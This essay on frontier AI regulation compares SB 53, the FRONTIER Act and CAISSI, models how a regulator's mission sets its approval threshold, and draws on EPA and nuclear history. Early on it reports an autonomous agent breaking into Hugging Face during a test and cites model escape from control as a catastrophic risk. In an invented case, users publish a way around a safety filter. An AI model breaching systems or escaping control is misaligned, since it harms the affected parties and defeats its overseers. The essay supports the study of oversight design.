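# Choosing the lead regulator for frontier AI, and how its mission affects its strictness

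## What a lead regulator for frontier AI does

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, the systems behind the leading chatbots, coding tools and autonomous agents. "Most capable" is too vague for a statute, so lawmakers usually use numerical thresholds instead. California's frontier AI law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (a hundred trillion trillion) and places heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A lead regulator for frontier AI is the body with the main legal responsibility for setting, applying and enforcing rules on developers of these models.

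A lead regulator for frontier AI is mainly concerned with large, sudden harms. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do this in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or by escaping the control of its developer or user. Milder versions of the last two have already happened. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the AI company OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models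 had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test. Other authorities mostly handle everyday harms, such as biased hiring software or misuse of personal data. In the United States, this is often the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer-protection agency.

### The jobs

Seven jobs come up in laws and proposals. The first is setting standards for what a developer's safety measures must include. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill, would give a new Under Secretary in the Commerce Department 180 days to do this. One of the bill's two sponsors was reworking it in late 2026, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

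The second is testing models. The US Commerce Department already has a testing center, CAISI, but nobody in government or industry has a legal duty to listen to it, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out. Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, also tests models without regulatory powers.

Third, a regulator may receive incident reports. California requires developers to report a critical safety incident to its Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

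Fourth, it may license private firms to judge a developer's safety measures from the inside. The FRONTIER Act calls these firms independent verification organizations. Under the bill, the Under Secretary would have to find that a firm is independent of the AI industry and has an adequate plan for its assessments before licensing it. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the license if models the firm had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the firm had flagged the fault and the developer had ignored it.

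The remaining jobs are coercive: approving releases, ordering a halt, and issuing fines. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves drugs, and the Federal Aviation Administration approves types of aircraft. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal to extend approval to frontier AI, defines it as a regime in which a firm cannot legally market a product, or in some cases develop it, until a regulator has accepted experimental evidence of its safety.

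One body need not hold all seven. Under California's SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services collects the reports, the Attorney General sues for penalties, and the Department of Technology recommends changes to the definitions. The law gives no official the job of approving or stopping a release. The FRONTIER Act would make the Under Secretary responsible for rules and licenses, the Secretary of Commerce for halt orders, and the federal and state attorneys general for most lawsuits. "Lead" is therefore a matter of degree, and the lead regulators in two countries can have very little in common.

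### One release, from training to halt order

Suppose an invented company, Larkspur, has earned $6 billion over the past three years and spent $12 billion on AI development. That puts it in the top tier of the FRONTIER Act. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office explains how the Act works. In January, Larkspur starts training its next model.

By then the regulator has made its first decisions, on what a developer's safety framework must contain and which assessors may practise, and Larkspur has published a framework and hired an assessor. No official decides whether the training run may begin, whereas under the scheme in *Certified Safe* Larkspur would wait for an official to grant a training authorization that fixed the model's details, the timetable, the expected growth in its abilities and the security measures around it.

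Test results in June show that the model can give a novice useful help with one step in making a biological weapon, beyond what public sources supply. Larkspur adds a filter that blocks most such answers. The assessor must now judge whether the protection is adequate. The bill's test is whether the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. The bill does not require government approval for a release, so Larkspur may release the model as soon as it publishes a report on its capabilities and risks. An approval regulator would instead keep the model off the market until it found that the test results met a list of requirements it had drawn up with the company during training.

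In September, after the release, a group of users publishes a way around the filter. This may not count as a critical safety incident, because no one has been harmed and the model hasn't been stolen. But large developers must also report catastrophic risks that arise from their models, and Larkspur reports this one. If the assessor concludes that the danger is present or impending, it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce.

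This is the only stage at which the government has to make a decision about this particular model, and it has to do so quickly. The Secretary can suspend the model with a provisional order, which lapses after 45 days. A final order needs a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk and lapses after 90 days unless the Secretary makes a new one. Larkspur can demand an expedited hearing, where the Secretary has to justify the order. Later, the Secretary must decide whether Larkspur has met the conditions for lifting it.

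Several of these decisions depend on words that two competent officials could read differently. They could disagree about whether a filter that misses some of what it should block poses an "imminent" risk, or about how large the "anticipated benefits" are of a model that has been on sale for three months.

### Where the powers come from

A legislature gives an agency its powers. In the United States, it does this through an organic statute, which authorizes the agency to regulate an area and sets the limits of that area. *Regulatory Approaches to AI Liability* (Sharma and Rozenshtein, 2024) describes the powers such a statute can confer. Rulemaking allows an agency to issue binding rules, usually after it publishes a draft, invites comments and answers them. Adjudication is the application of rules to a particular case. Investigation can include subpoenas and audits, and enforcement ranges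 from warnings and fines to lawsuits. Some agencies have none of these powers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent body, for example, issues voluntary standards and guidelines.

In 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to block two models from the AI company Anthropic. According to Transformer, CAISSI appears to have tested one of them days before it went offline, with little effect on the outcome. The testing expertise and the power to block models were both in the Commerce Department, but under different legal authorities.

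A regulator's legal powers also have limits in practice. Sharma and Rozenshtein note that Congress controls agencies' budgets, and that political appointees lead many agencies and can reverse their predecessors' policies. They also note that US courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of its own powers as they did before the Supreme Court overturned the *Chevron* doctrine in 2024.

Much depends, too, on what kind of body holds the powers. Three types recur, and they differ in who stands over them:

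| | Who appoints its leaders | Who pays | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office inside a department | The department's head, or the head of government | The legislature, through the department's budget | The department's head and the head of government, as well as courts |
| Independent agency | Usually the head of government with the legislature's consent, for fixed terms | The legislature, or the industry through compulsory fees | Courts and the legislature; the head of government cannot direct or dismiss its leaders at will |
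| Self-regulatory organization | Largely the member companies, often with some seats for outsiders | The member companies | The government agency that supervises it, as well as courts |

An office inside a department is the cheapest and quickest to set up because it can borrow its host's lawyers, staff and legal authority. The drawback, according to the Special Competitive Studies Project's *AI Governance Authority Options Memo* (2023), is pressure from the host to fit the new mission to its older ones. The FRONTIER Act would create an office of this type. According to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, the Act establishes the Under Secretary in only a single line of the definitions, which names the post and lets the Secretary fill it.

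CAISSI shows how superiors can intervene in such an office. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director after four days, and in June the administration stopped the center from publishing its model assessments. By October officials planned to have three of its senior staff report to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) puts the center's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It also reports that critics of the move fear politics will bias the findings, while others expect the center to gain prominence and perhaps money.

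An independent agency is designed to have more protection from that kind of intervention, but how much of it survives depends on the courts. It also costs the most to set up. The Special Competitive Studies Project notes that independent US agencies and the departments under the president cannot compel each other to adopt a position, so a new AI commission would have to persuade the security agencies to cooperate. A self-regulatory organization makes and enforces rules for the industry that funds it, under government supervision. For example, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority polices US stockbrokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission.

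### What "strict" means

Strictness here means how much evidence of safety a regulator demands before it allows something, and how readily it stops or punishes what falls short. An outsider can observe five parts of it.

A lead regulator's reach depends first on whom the rules cover. A rival House bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns, but it covers only incidents that occur outside structured testing and involve systems offered to third parties. The Hugging Face breach began inside a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released, so the bill's toughest powers might never have applied. Coverage can also narrow over time. The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary raise its size thresholds but not lower them, so the regulator could use them to release companies from the rules but not to bring more in.

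The amount of evidence required also varies. SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their own risk assessments. The FRONTIER Act would add an annual outside audit for large developers and, for the very largest, continuing review by a licensed assessor. *Certified Safe* calls for the most evidence, with a planned set of experiments for each requirement.

When the evidence is unclear, the side with the burden of proof loses. If nobody can tell how dangerous the hole in Larkspur's filter is, an approval regulator refuses the model because the company has not shown that it is safe. Under the FRONTIER Act, the model stays on the market because the burden is on the Secretary to show that it is dangerous.

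The law also determines what happens if the regulator does nothing, whether from caution, overwork or a vacant directorship. In 1938, Congress gave the FDA 60 days to reject an unsafe drug, after which the company could sell it. The 1962 amendments extended the period to 180 days, required evidence that drugs work, and ended automatic approval when the FDA did not respond. A FRONTIER Act halt order resembles the 1938 law in that it expires unless the Secretary acts again.

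Finally, the laws differ in how much a violation can cost. California's SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation. The FRONTIER Act's ordinary cap is $1 million per violation per day, so a breach that lasts a month could cost $30 million, and defying a halt order could cost $10 million a day. Larkspur, with revenue of $6 billion over three years, takes in about $5.5 million a day. It would earn back SB 53's maximum penalty in less than five hours, but each day of defying a halt order could cost it nearly two days' revenue. These figures are maximums, and they deter violations only if officials seek penalties.

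A stricter regulator is not necessarily a better one. It will make fewer false approvals (allowing models it should have stopped) but usually more false refusals (stopping or delaying models it should have allowed). False refusals harm patients who wait longer for a treatment that a blocked or delayed model would have helped to find, and these patients are harder to count than the victims of an accident.

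### Mission, dual mandate and capture

Legislators can set the size thresholds and the maximum fine in advance, but officials have to judge how much evidence is enough in each case. That judgment depends partly on the regulator's mission, meaning what its statute and political superiors tell it to achieve and what its staff believe they are there to do. The US road-safety regulator crash-tests cars, publishes the results and sets national standards. ABC News describes its mission as saving lives and lowering the economic costs of crashes. CAISSI's mission is less clear. It began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence since autumn 2026. In *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects members of Congress to ask how the mission changed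 along with the names.

A dual mandate is a legal duty on one body both to promote an industry and to protect the public from it, so the body's superiors can fault it if the industry grows slowly. A test that weighs benefits against risks, like the one Larkspur's assessor had to apply, is different because it governs only a single decision about a single model.

A regulator is captured when its decisions are steered away from the public interest and toward the interests of those it regulates. The Special Competitive Studies Project mentions two ordinary ways this can happen, which are that staff hope for jobs in the industry and that the agency depends on the industry's fees. A lenient decision does not prove capture, because the evidence may have favored the company. A dual mandate is not capture either, because officials who go easy on a company when their statute requires them to help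 it grow are doing what the legislature asked.

One House bill would give the power to halt a model to Commerce, and the other would give it to Homeland Security. Suppose Congress settled on a single text and had only to choose the department. The officials who received the report on Larkspur's filter would have the same evidence and legal test in either case. Would the two departments apply the statute differently?

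## Predicting how strict a body will be from its mission

Officials at Commerce and Homeland Security could read the same report on Larkspur's filter, agree on how dangerous the model is, and still reach opposite decisions. This could happen if one group would take most of the blame for a disaster and the other would get most of the credit for a successful product. A short formula shows how large that difference must be to change a decision.

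### The approval cut-off

Let B be the benefit of releasing a model, H the harm if something goes seriously wrong, and p the probability that it does. The expected harm is p × H. A regulator who cares equally about benefit and harm approves the model when B is larger than p × H. Most officials have reasons to care more about one than the other, so each side of the comparison needs a weight:

approve if (weight on benefit × B) > (weight on harm × p × H)

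Dividing both sides by (weight on harm × H) gives the cut-off, p*, which is the highest probability of serious harm the regulator will accept:

p* = (weight on benefit × B) / (weight on harm × H)

A regulator with a lower cut-off is stricter. It also demands more evidence, because a developer usually needs more tests to show that a risk is below 0.25% than to show that it is below 2%.

Suppose a model would bring $10 billion in benefits and could do $1 trillion of harm. These figures and the weights below are invented. An even-handed regulator gives the benefit and the harm full weight, so the highest chance of harm it accepts is $10 billion divided by $1 trillion, or 1%. A safety board gets credit for only a quarter of the benefit but takes the blame for all the harm, so its limit is 0.25%. A growth ministry gets credit for all the benefit but takes the blame for only half the harm, so its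 limit is 2%.

| | Weight on benefit | Weight on harm | Cut-off | Model with p = 0.5% | Model with p = 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety board | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25% | Refuses | Refuses |
| Even-handed regulator | 1 | 1 | 1% | Approves | Refuses |
| Growth ministry | 1 | 0.5 | 2% | Approves | Approves |

At 0.5%, the expected harm is $5 billion, half the benefit, so the safety board's false refusal costs the public $5 billion on average. At 1.5%, the expected harm is $15 billion, and the growth ministry's false approval also costs the public $5 billion on average.

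All three bodies would approve a model with a 0.1% probability of causing a catastrophe and refuse one with a 5% probability. Mission changes the decision only between 0.25% and 2%. The ends of that range differ by a factor of eight, and two competent assessors could well disagree by more than that about the probability of an unprecedented catastrophe. Better testing might therefore change more decisions than choosing a different department.

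The formula leaves out the option of waiting. *Protection without Capture* (Carpenter 2004) mathematically models an agency that can ask for more studies and finds its approvals hard to reverse. Such an agency waits beyond the point where a product's apparent danger falls below its benefit, because further information is itself valuable.

To see why, suppose a model has a three-in-four chance of being fairly safe (p = 0.2%) and a one-in-four chance of being dangerous (p = 2.6%). The average is 0.8%, so the even-handed regulator could approve it now for an expected net gain of $2 billion. Suppose also that three months of tests would show whether the model is dangerous, at a cost of $1 billion in delayed benefits. Three times in four, the regulator would then approve the model and gain $7 billion. Otherwise it would refuse and gain nothing. Waiting is therefore worth $5.25 billion on average,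 more than approving now, so some delays that seem overcautious are sensible.

By contrast, Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2014), writing about drugs, argue that a decision-maker with many decisions ahead should prefer the less familiar of two risks with the same expected size, because there is more to learn from it. That advice suits products that a regulator can withdraw after learning of a problem. It therefore suits an AI model that runs on its developer's servers, where the developer can switch it off, better than one that thousands of people have downloaded and nobody can recall.

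### Where the weights come from

Blame is the most familiar source of strictness. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay the Introduction*, an essay hostile to the US drug regulator, compares the deaths of two children. If one dies from a drug's side effects, reporters interview the parents and Congress may summon the officials who approved the drug. If the other dies while a drug that would have cured the disease is still under review, the parents will probably never know. The essay quotes Henry Miller, who led the FDA team reviewing genetically engineered insulin in the early 1980s. His team was ready to recommend approval after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. His supervisor agreed that the evidence was compelling but refused to sign, because a fast approval would look bad if anything went wrong.

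Alexander Schmidt, a former head of the FDA, made a similar complaint about Congress. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Danger of Too Much Caution* quotes him as saying that the agency could not find one case of a congressional committee investigating a failure to approve a new drug, while hearings criticizing approvals were too frequent to count. The institute campaigns against regulation, and Miller is a longstanding critic of the FDA. These accounts are good evidence that the incentive exists, but they can't show how many useful drugs the agency delayed.

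The asymmetry can also change. Even the hostile essay acknowledges that organized, vocal AIDS patients put pressure on the FDA over delays. With frontier AI, false refusals might be easier to see than they are with drugs, because a halt order would take away a product that people already use, and the developer could afford to complain loudly. False approvals might be harder to see, because a cyberattack may leave no trace of which model helped. Patients waiting for a treatment would still go unnoticed, but overall an AI regulator could face less pressure toward caution than the FDA does.

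An agency's reputation affects its strictness in the same way as blame, but for longer. Carpenter sees the FDA's reputation for protecting consumers as a political asset that brings public support, wins new powers, deflects attacks and helps with recruitment. The agency's refusal to approve thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, helped it gain wider discretion from Congress in 1962. Every approval puts some of that reputation at risk. *Reputation and Power*, Carpenter's history of the agency, describes its reputation as both the main source of its power and a limit on it. A new AI office would have no such reputation to protect. It would have reason to become cautious if its early successes came from catching dangerous models, but to stay lenient if they came from quick, painless reviews.

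Staff also bring the habits of their professions. In *Bureaucracy* (1989), James Q. Wilson argued that officials work hard even though their pay hardly depends on it partly because they have a sense of mission, which lets managers rely less on other rewards. The 2004 draft of *The Motivation and Bias of Bureaucrats* collects evidence of how much outlooks differ between professions. In a 1964 survey of social workers, 83% regarded service to their clients as important, while only 9% mentioned obligations to taxpayers or the general public. Studies of police officers found a cynical view of human nature and frustration that the public did not help them convict suspects. An AI regulator that hired mainly security engineers, who are trained to assume that someone will find a way past the filter, would probably have a lower cut-off than one that hired mainly trade officials.

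People choose to work for a regulator partly because of their views. Prendergast (2007), in *The Motivation and Bias of Bureaucrats*, argues that officials who care about the outcome work harder, but that self-selection doesn't necessarily give an employer the bias it wants. In his theory, if opinions differ enough, the job attracts both the people who most strongly share the agency's purpose and those who want to thwart it. Moderates have less reason to accept the salary. An AI regulator that paid less than AI companies might therefore attract people who fear a catastrophe from AI and people who think regulation itself would be disastrous. Higher pay would give existing staff more reason to stay, but it would also attract applicants who only wanted the money.

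Prendergast argues that whether staff should be sympathetic or suspicious depends on what the people they deal with want. A patient wants heart surgery only if he needs it, so a doctor who cares about him will work hard to get the diagnosis right. A tax cheat wants to avoid an audit at least as much as an honest taxpayer does, so a suspicious inspector will dig harder than a sympathetic one. An AI developer wants permission to release its model whether or not the model is dangerous, so its position is closer to the taxpayer's. The developer will also appeal against a mistaken refusal but keep quiet about a mistaken approval, so superiors will correct mistaken refusals more often.

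Both points favor skeptical staff. They are weaker if developers must pay for the damage their models do, because developers would then want to find the dangers too. They are also hard to reconcile with the critics' account of the FDA, in which mistaken refusals are the errors that go uncorrected. Drug companies notice when the FDA turns them down, but according to the hostile essay they are reluctant to antagonize an agency that will judge their next product. Frontier developers would be in the same position if they needed approval for every new model.

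Promotion is also easier to measure than protection. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) shows that when a worker has several tasks and the employer rewards the one that is easy to measure, the worker puts less effort into the one that is hard to measure. A department can report how much AI investment it attracted last year, but not how many attacks it prevented. The staff of a body with a dual mandate will therefore tend to neglect protection if their superiors judge the body by its annual figures.

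A single mission also makes it easier to judge how good officials are. *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part I* (Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole, 1999) analyzes workers whose main reward is the impression their results make on future employers. *Part II* applies this analysis to government agencies and finds that multiple missions weaken officials' incentives. If the head of a safety board misses a dangerous model, observers conclude that she is bad at her job. If she also had to attract investment, they can't tell whether she was incompetent or was spending her time on that instead. The problem is worse when outsiders don't know which missions an agency is pursuing, as may be the case with CAISSI after two name changes. Officials with a narrow mission work harder at it, so a narrow mission would make a safety board stricter and an office that only promotes the industry more lenient.

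### Which harms the mission counts

So far H has been a single number, but officials have to decide which harms to include in it. Two more invented models each have $10 billion in benefits. Model X would do $12 billion of expected harm by giving a hostile state new military capabilities, and $2 billion through fraud against consumers. For Model Y, those two figures are reversed. A regulator that counts both harms equally refuses both models, because each does $14 billion of expected harm. A security agency that counts only harm from the hostile state refuses X and approves Y. A consumer-protection agency that counts only fraud approves X and refuses Y. Either agency could look strict or lenient to someone who saw only one of its decisions.

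A narrow mission affects what officials know as well as what they care about. *Optimal Agency Bias and Regulatory Review* (Bubb and Warren, 2014) starts from the problem that officials may not make the effort to find information. The 2012 draft of the paper suggests that this is one reason governments assign the environment and national security to separate agencies. Each agency can gather staff who care strongly about one goal and will work to learn about it. The security agency in the example may therefore have no estimate of the fraud that Model Y would cause, because nobody there tried to find out.

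A body's mission can also affect which benefits it counts. A defense department might refuse a model that foreigners could steal but welcome an equally dangerous one that gave its own forces an advantage. These are predictions from theory, and security agencies might behave differently. But the Commerce Department's use of export controls against two Anthropic models in 2026 fits the pattern, because a department known for promoting business acted strictly under a power that concerns foreign access.

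Larkspur's filter is an easier case, because officials in both departments would count deaths from a biological weapon. They would more likely differ over how much weight to give the sales and research that a halt order would interrupt.

### What can outweigh the mission

The Federal Trade Commission shows how much an agency can change while its basic job stays the same. Congress created it in 1914, and by 1969 many people regarded it as moribund, according to Bubb and Warren's draft. President Nixon promised to revive it. His first new chairman, Caspar Weinberger, dismissed 18 of its 31 most senior staff in about six months. The next, Miles Kirkpatrick, replaced about a third of the middle and lower ranks with people committed to consumer protection.

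The commission then brought more cases. After Congress gave it clear power in 1975 to write industry-wide rules, it proposed them for used cars, eyeglasses, vocational schools and other trades. Michael Pertschuk, whom President Carter appointed as chairman in 1977, went further. A proposal to restrict television advertising to children caused a backlash, and Congress curtailed the commission's powers. Anyone forecasting from the commission's founding mission would have missed both the revival and the backlash, and would have done better to look at the beliefs of its staff, at least until Congress stepped in.

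The White House can also overrule an agency whose staff and statute agree. The Clean Air Act of 1970 barred the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) from considering economic costs when it set its rules, which is like giving the benefit side of the formula a weight of zero. After the EPA circulated draft guidelines for the states in April 1971, the White House budget office required the agency to clear its rules before issuing them, and blocked publication. In the final version, in August, the EPA gave the states more flexibility and told them to consider the economic impact. William Ruckelshaus, the EPA's head, later insisted to the Senate that he had made the final decision on the changes. In September 2011, President Obama's White House stopped a tighter ozone standard that his EPA had proposed the year before.

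Courts also affect how strict a regulator can be. In 1973, a federal appeals court upheld a Federal Trade Commission rule requiring gasoline pumps to display octane ratings, recognizing a rulemaking power that many lawyers had doubted. Courts were unusually deferential to the FDA in the same period. Vincent Kleinfeld, a lawyer who had worked both for and against the government, wrote in 1970 that not one judge in a hundred would rule against the agency once it claimed a danger. A new AI regulator could not count on such deference, especially now that US courts no longer defer to agencies' readings of their own powers.

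How a regulator is funded can change its decisions even if its stated mission stays the same. In 1992, Congress let the FDA collect fees from drug companies and tied the fees to deadlines for reviewing applications, which made delay easy to measure. Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) reports Carpenter's view that the flaws in US drug review stem from legislation meant to balance public safety against prompt approval, and not only from profit-driven companies or inept officials.

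A regulator's strictness also depends on who is applying. In Carpenter's theory, companies that submit many products get faster approvals, even if their safety records are worse than average, because the regulator is less uncertain about them. In *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*, Carpenter and Ting find that when testing is short, false approvals are more likely for large companies' products, and false refusals mainly affect small companies. With long testing, the pattern reverses. A frontier AI regulator that relied on a few weeks of tests might therefore be too lenient with the leading developers and too strict with their challengers, whatever its mission.

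Despite these exceptions, the formula is useful, but it is easy to abuse because anyone can find a pair of weights that explains a past decision. To predict a decision, an analyst has to set the weights beforehand from things outsiders can observe: what legislators ask about at hearings, which figures the body publishes each year, where its staff worked before, and who can dismiss its head. If the body then decides differently than predicted, either the weights were wrong or something stronger than mission influenced the decision.

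### Choosing a biased body on purpose

Bubb and Warren argue that a government often should not choose an even-handed regulator. They imagine a president appointing the head of an agency that has to search for dangers and then write rules to control them. An agency head who shares the president's views would write the rules the president wants but would not search hard enough. One who cares more about the danger would search harder but write stricter rules than the president wants.

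The mathematics shows why some bias can help the president. Suppose the president gives the benefits of regulation a weight of 1, and count the value of the president's ideal rule as 100. An agency that gives them a weight of 1.2 writes a rule 20% tighter than the president would like. In the 2012 draft, where the cost of a rule rises with the square of its tightness, that rule is still worth 96 to the president. The agency values it at 144, compared with 100 for an agency that shares the president's views, so it has a much stronger reason to look for dangers. The trade-off gets worse as the bias grows, and at a weight of 2 the rules are so tight that their costs cancel out their benefits to the president.

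If the agency finds the dangers but a more moderate reviewer, who agrees with the president, decides how tight the rules should be, each rule is worth the full 100 again. An agency with a weight of 2 values each rule at 300, compared with 400 if it wrote the rules itself. Review therefore reduces its effort somewhat, but it still searches much harder than an agency that shares the president's views. This lets the president appoint a much more zealous agency head than would be wise without the reviewer. For frontier AI, this might mean letting the safety board investigate models and allowing companies to appeal to an even-handed reviewer, who would overturn the board's refusal at p = 0.5% and uphold it at 1.5%.

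This depends on the board reporting what it finds. An agency that discovers a danger is small may keep quiet, so that the reviewer assumes an average danger and allows a tighter rule. In one version of the theory, half the dangers are three times as serious as the other half. The agency then reports honestly only if it weighs harm against benefit no more than 1.5 times as heavily as the reviewer does. The invented safety board weighs harm four times as heavily as an even-handed reviewer, so it would be far above that limit.

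Bubb and Warren expect presidents to appoint less biased staff where the questions are highly technical and few outside groups can supply the missing information. Frontier AI fits that description fairly well. A government that wanted a zealous safety board would need to give the reviewer its own testers, or have the outside assessors send their reports to both the board and the reviewer.

Reviewing a regulator's decisions introduces its own bias. Critics of the White House office that reviews US regulations point out that it examines decisions to act but not decisions not to act, and that its changes tend to weaken rules. They also doubt that agencies are overzealous. A reviewer of AI regulation that heard only companies' appeals against halt orders could correct false refusals, but it would never examine a dangerous model that the regulator had left on the market. It could restrain the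 safety board but not the growth ministry. If a government chose a lead regulator inclined to promote the industry, it would need a reviewer that could reopen approvals.

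## What happened when safety was taken from agencies that promoted the industry

If mission affects strictness, a regulator should become stricter when a government moves it out of a department that promotes the industry. Five well-known moves test this: those of the American regulators of nuclear power, pesticides and mines, the British regulator of offshore oil, and the Japanese regulator of nuclear power.

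The effect of moving safety to another agency is hard to isolate because governments rarely change only the department. They often pass a new law and hire more inspectors at the same time, and they often act because a disaster has frightened everyone, including the companies. Any of these could make a regulator stricter without a move. The pesticide case comes closest to isolating the effect, because a new agency applied the old law for almost two years.

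### Pesticides: a new agency with an old law

In the 1960s, a division of the Department of Agriculture registered all pesticides in the United States, according to the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. The department's main job was to help farmers, who wanted pesticides. At a congressional hearing in 1963 or 1964, a committee member told department officials that the committee was mainly interested in agriculture, and asked how the rules were working "to help us, rather than to hurt us". An official who heard that would expect more trouble from refusing a pesticide than from approving one.

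The 1947 law required companies to register every pesticide they sold across state lines and to show that it was safe and effective. If a company broke the rules, officials could seize the shipment, cancel the registration or ask the Justice Department to prosecute. GAO's *Pesticides*, a 1974 audit, found that officials referred no manufacturers for prosecution from fiscal year 1959 through 1968.

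The newly created EPA took over on December 2, 1970, and Congress did not amend the law until October 21, 1972. In fiscal 1972 (July 1971 to June 1972), which falls entirely between those dates, the EPA referred 39 cases for prosecution. It referred more than 250 the next year, but Congress amended the law almost four months into that year, which may explain some of the increase.

The move to the EPA probably explains much of the rise from 0 to 39. No new law had taken effect, and no single disaster had prompted the move, although Rachel Carson's book *Silent Spring* had made pesticides a public worry since 1962. More money for laboratories is also an unlikely explanation. The Department of Agriculture kept the laboratory in Kerrville, Texas, that tested pesticides for pets and livestock, and the EPA could not find a replacement. In the 18 months to June 1972, the EPA collected 9,344 samples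 but tested only 19% of them for safety.

The increase in prosecutions may have begun under Agriculture, however, because GAO had criticized the lack of them in September 1968 and describes the increase after that as steady. GAO's audits also use "EPA" for decisions made before the EPA existed. For example, *Environmental Protection Agency Efforts To Remove Hazardous Pesticides*, from April 1973, credits the EPA with suspending or canceling about 3,200 registrations in fiscal 1970 and 1971, although Agriculture was in charge for the first 17 of those 24 months.

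The insecticide DDT allows a closer comparison, because Agriculture and the EPA both took a position on it. A manufacturer that appealed the cancellation of a pesticide's registration could keep selling the product during the appeal, and by October 1972 some appeals had lasted two and a half years. The manufacturers of DDT and three related insecticides appealed to keep particular uses, including some that Agriculture considered essential because farmers had no safe and effective substitute. In April 1972, the EPA's hearing examiner recommended keeping DDT's essential uses. In June, Ruckelshaus, as head of the EPA, overruled him and ended almost all remaining uses, effective at the end of the year. The 1947 law still applied when Ruckelshaus made this decision, and GAO notes that the October amendments did not change the grounds for cancellation.

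Ruckelshaus started the process because a federal appeals court ordered the EPA in January 1971 to issue cancellation notices for all uses of DDT. Environmentalists had brought the case while Agriculture was in charge, and the court might have forced Agriculture to issue the same notices. But the court left the final decision to the agency, and the EPA and Agriculture disagreed about what it should be.

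The EPA was much less strict about products that did not work. In the same 18 months, its laboratories found that 25% of the disinfectants and 32% of the rat and mouse poisons they tested were ineffective. It asked manufacturers to recall only 90 of the 559 faulty shipments, and in fiscal 1972 it canceled just three registrations for ineffectiveness. One failing product was a sanitizer for restaurants and milk plants whose label falsely claimed that it worked in hard water. In March 1969, when he still worked for the Department of Agriculture, the head of the government's disinfectant testers recommended canceling its registration. The EPA announced in November 1971 that it intended to do so, but in January 1974 the company could still sell the sanitizer with the old label.

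This fits the earlier prediction that an agency's mission affects which harms it counts. A weak disinfectant can kill a hospital patient, but it isn't pollution, and the EPA dealt with weak disinfectants about as slowly as the Department of Agriculture had. Even on its central concerns, the EPA did not become consistently strict. More than a decade after the move, GAO's *Stronger Enforcement Needed Against Misuse of Pesticides* (1981) found improvements but also questionable enforcement by both the EPA and the states.

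### American nuclear power: the rules tightened before the move

The conflict of missions was sharper at the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). From 1954 it had to build nuclear weapons, encourage companies to use nuclear power and protect the public from the dangers. The AEC gave priority to weapons and promotion, which gradually damaged its credibility on safety, according to an official history from its successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

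The AEC's handling of emergency cooling for reactors is an example. As reactors grew in the 1960s, engineers realized that a melted core might break through the building meant to contain it, so safety depended on a backup system that would flood the core with water if a pipe broke. The AEC planned a test reactor in Idaho to find out whether such systems worked. According to the NRC history, the AEC then moved money from this and other safety research to the fast breeder, a new type of reactor that its chairman, Glenn Seaborg, called a priority national goal. The AEC's regulatory staff and its safety advisers complained, without success.

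In small-scale experiments at the Idaho site in late 1970 and early 1971, about 90% of the emergency cooling water flowed out through the break without reaching the core. The model core was only 9 inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor, so the result established little for certain about real plants. But the AEC tried to keep the result secret, even from the congressional committee that oversaw its work. The news could have slowed the licensing of new plants and weakened support for the breeder reactor.

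In this case, promotion affected safety mainly through the regulatory staff's superiors. The staff wanted the research, but their superiors, who were also responsible for the breeder, controlled the budget and decided what to disclose. Putting the same staff under different superiors could therefore have made a large difference.

Congress separated nuclear safety regulation from the promotion of nuclear power in the Energy Reorganization Act, which President Ford signed on October 11, 1974. *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025) recounts that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began work on January 19, 1975, and a separate agency took over energy research. Almost 2,000 regulatory staff moved to the NRC, and the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 remained the basis for licensing. No reactor disaster had prompted the split. According to the NRC, both supporters and critics of nuclear power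 wanted it.

The move from the AEC to the NRC is a less clean test than pesticides because the AEC had already started to tighten its rules. In June 1971, after the bad test results, it issued interim cooling standards that would force some plants to run at lower power. The same month, it proposed design targets for routine releases of radiation that were about a hundred times lower than its existing public limit of 0.5 rem a year. Plants could meet much lower targets because most of them already released less than 3% of what the old limit allowed. The NRC adopted a version of the targets in 1975, within its first few months, so a rule the AEC had proposed would count as the NRC's in a simple before-and-after comparison.

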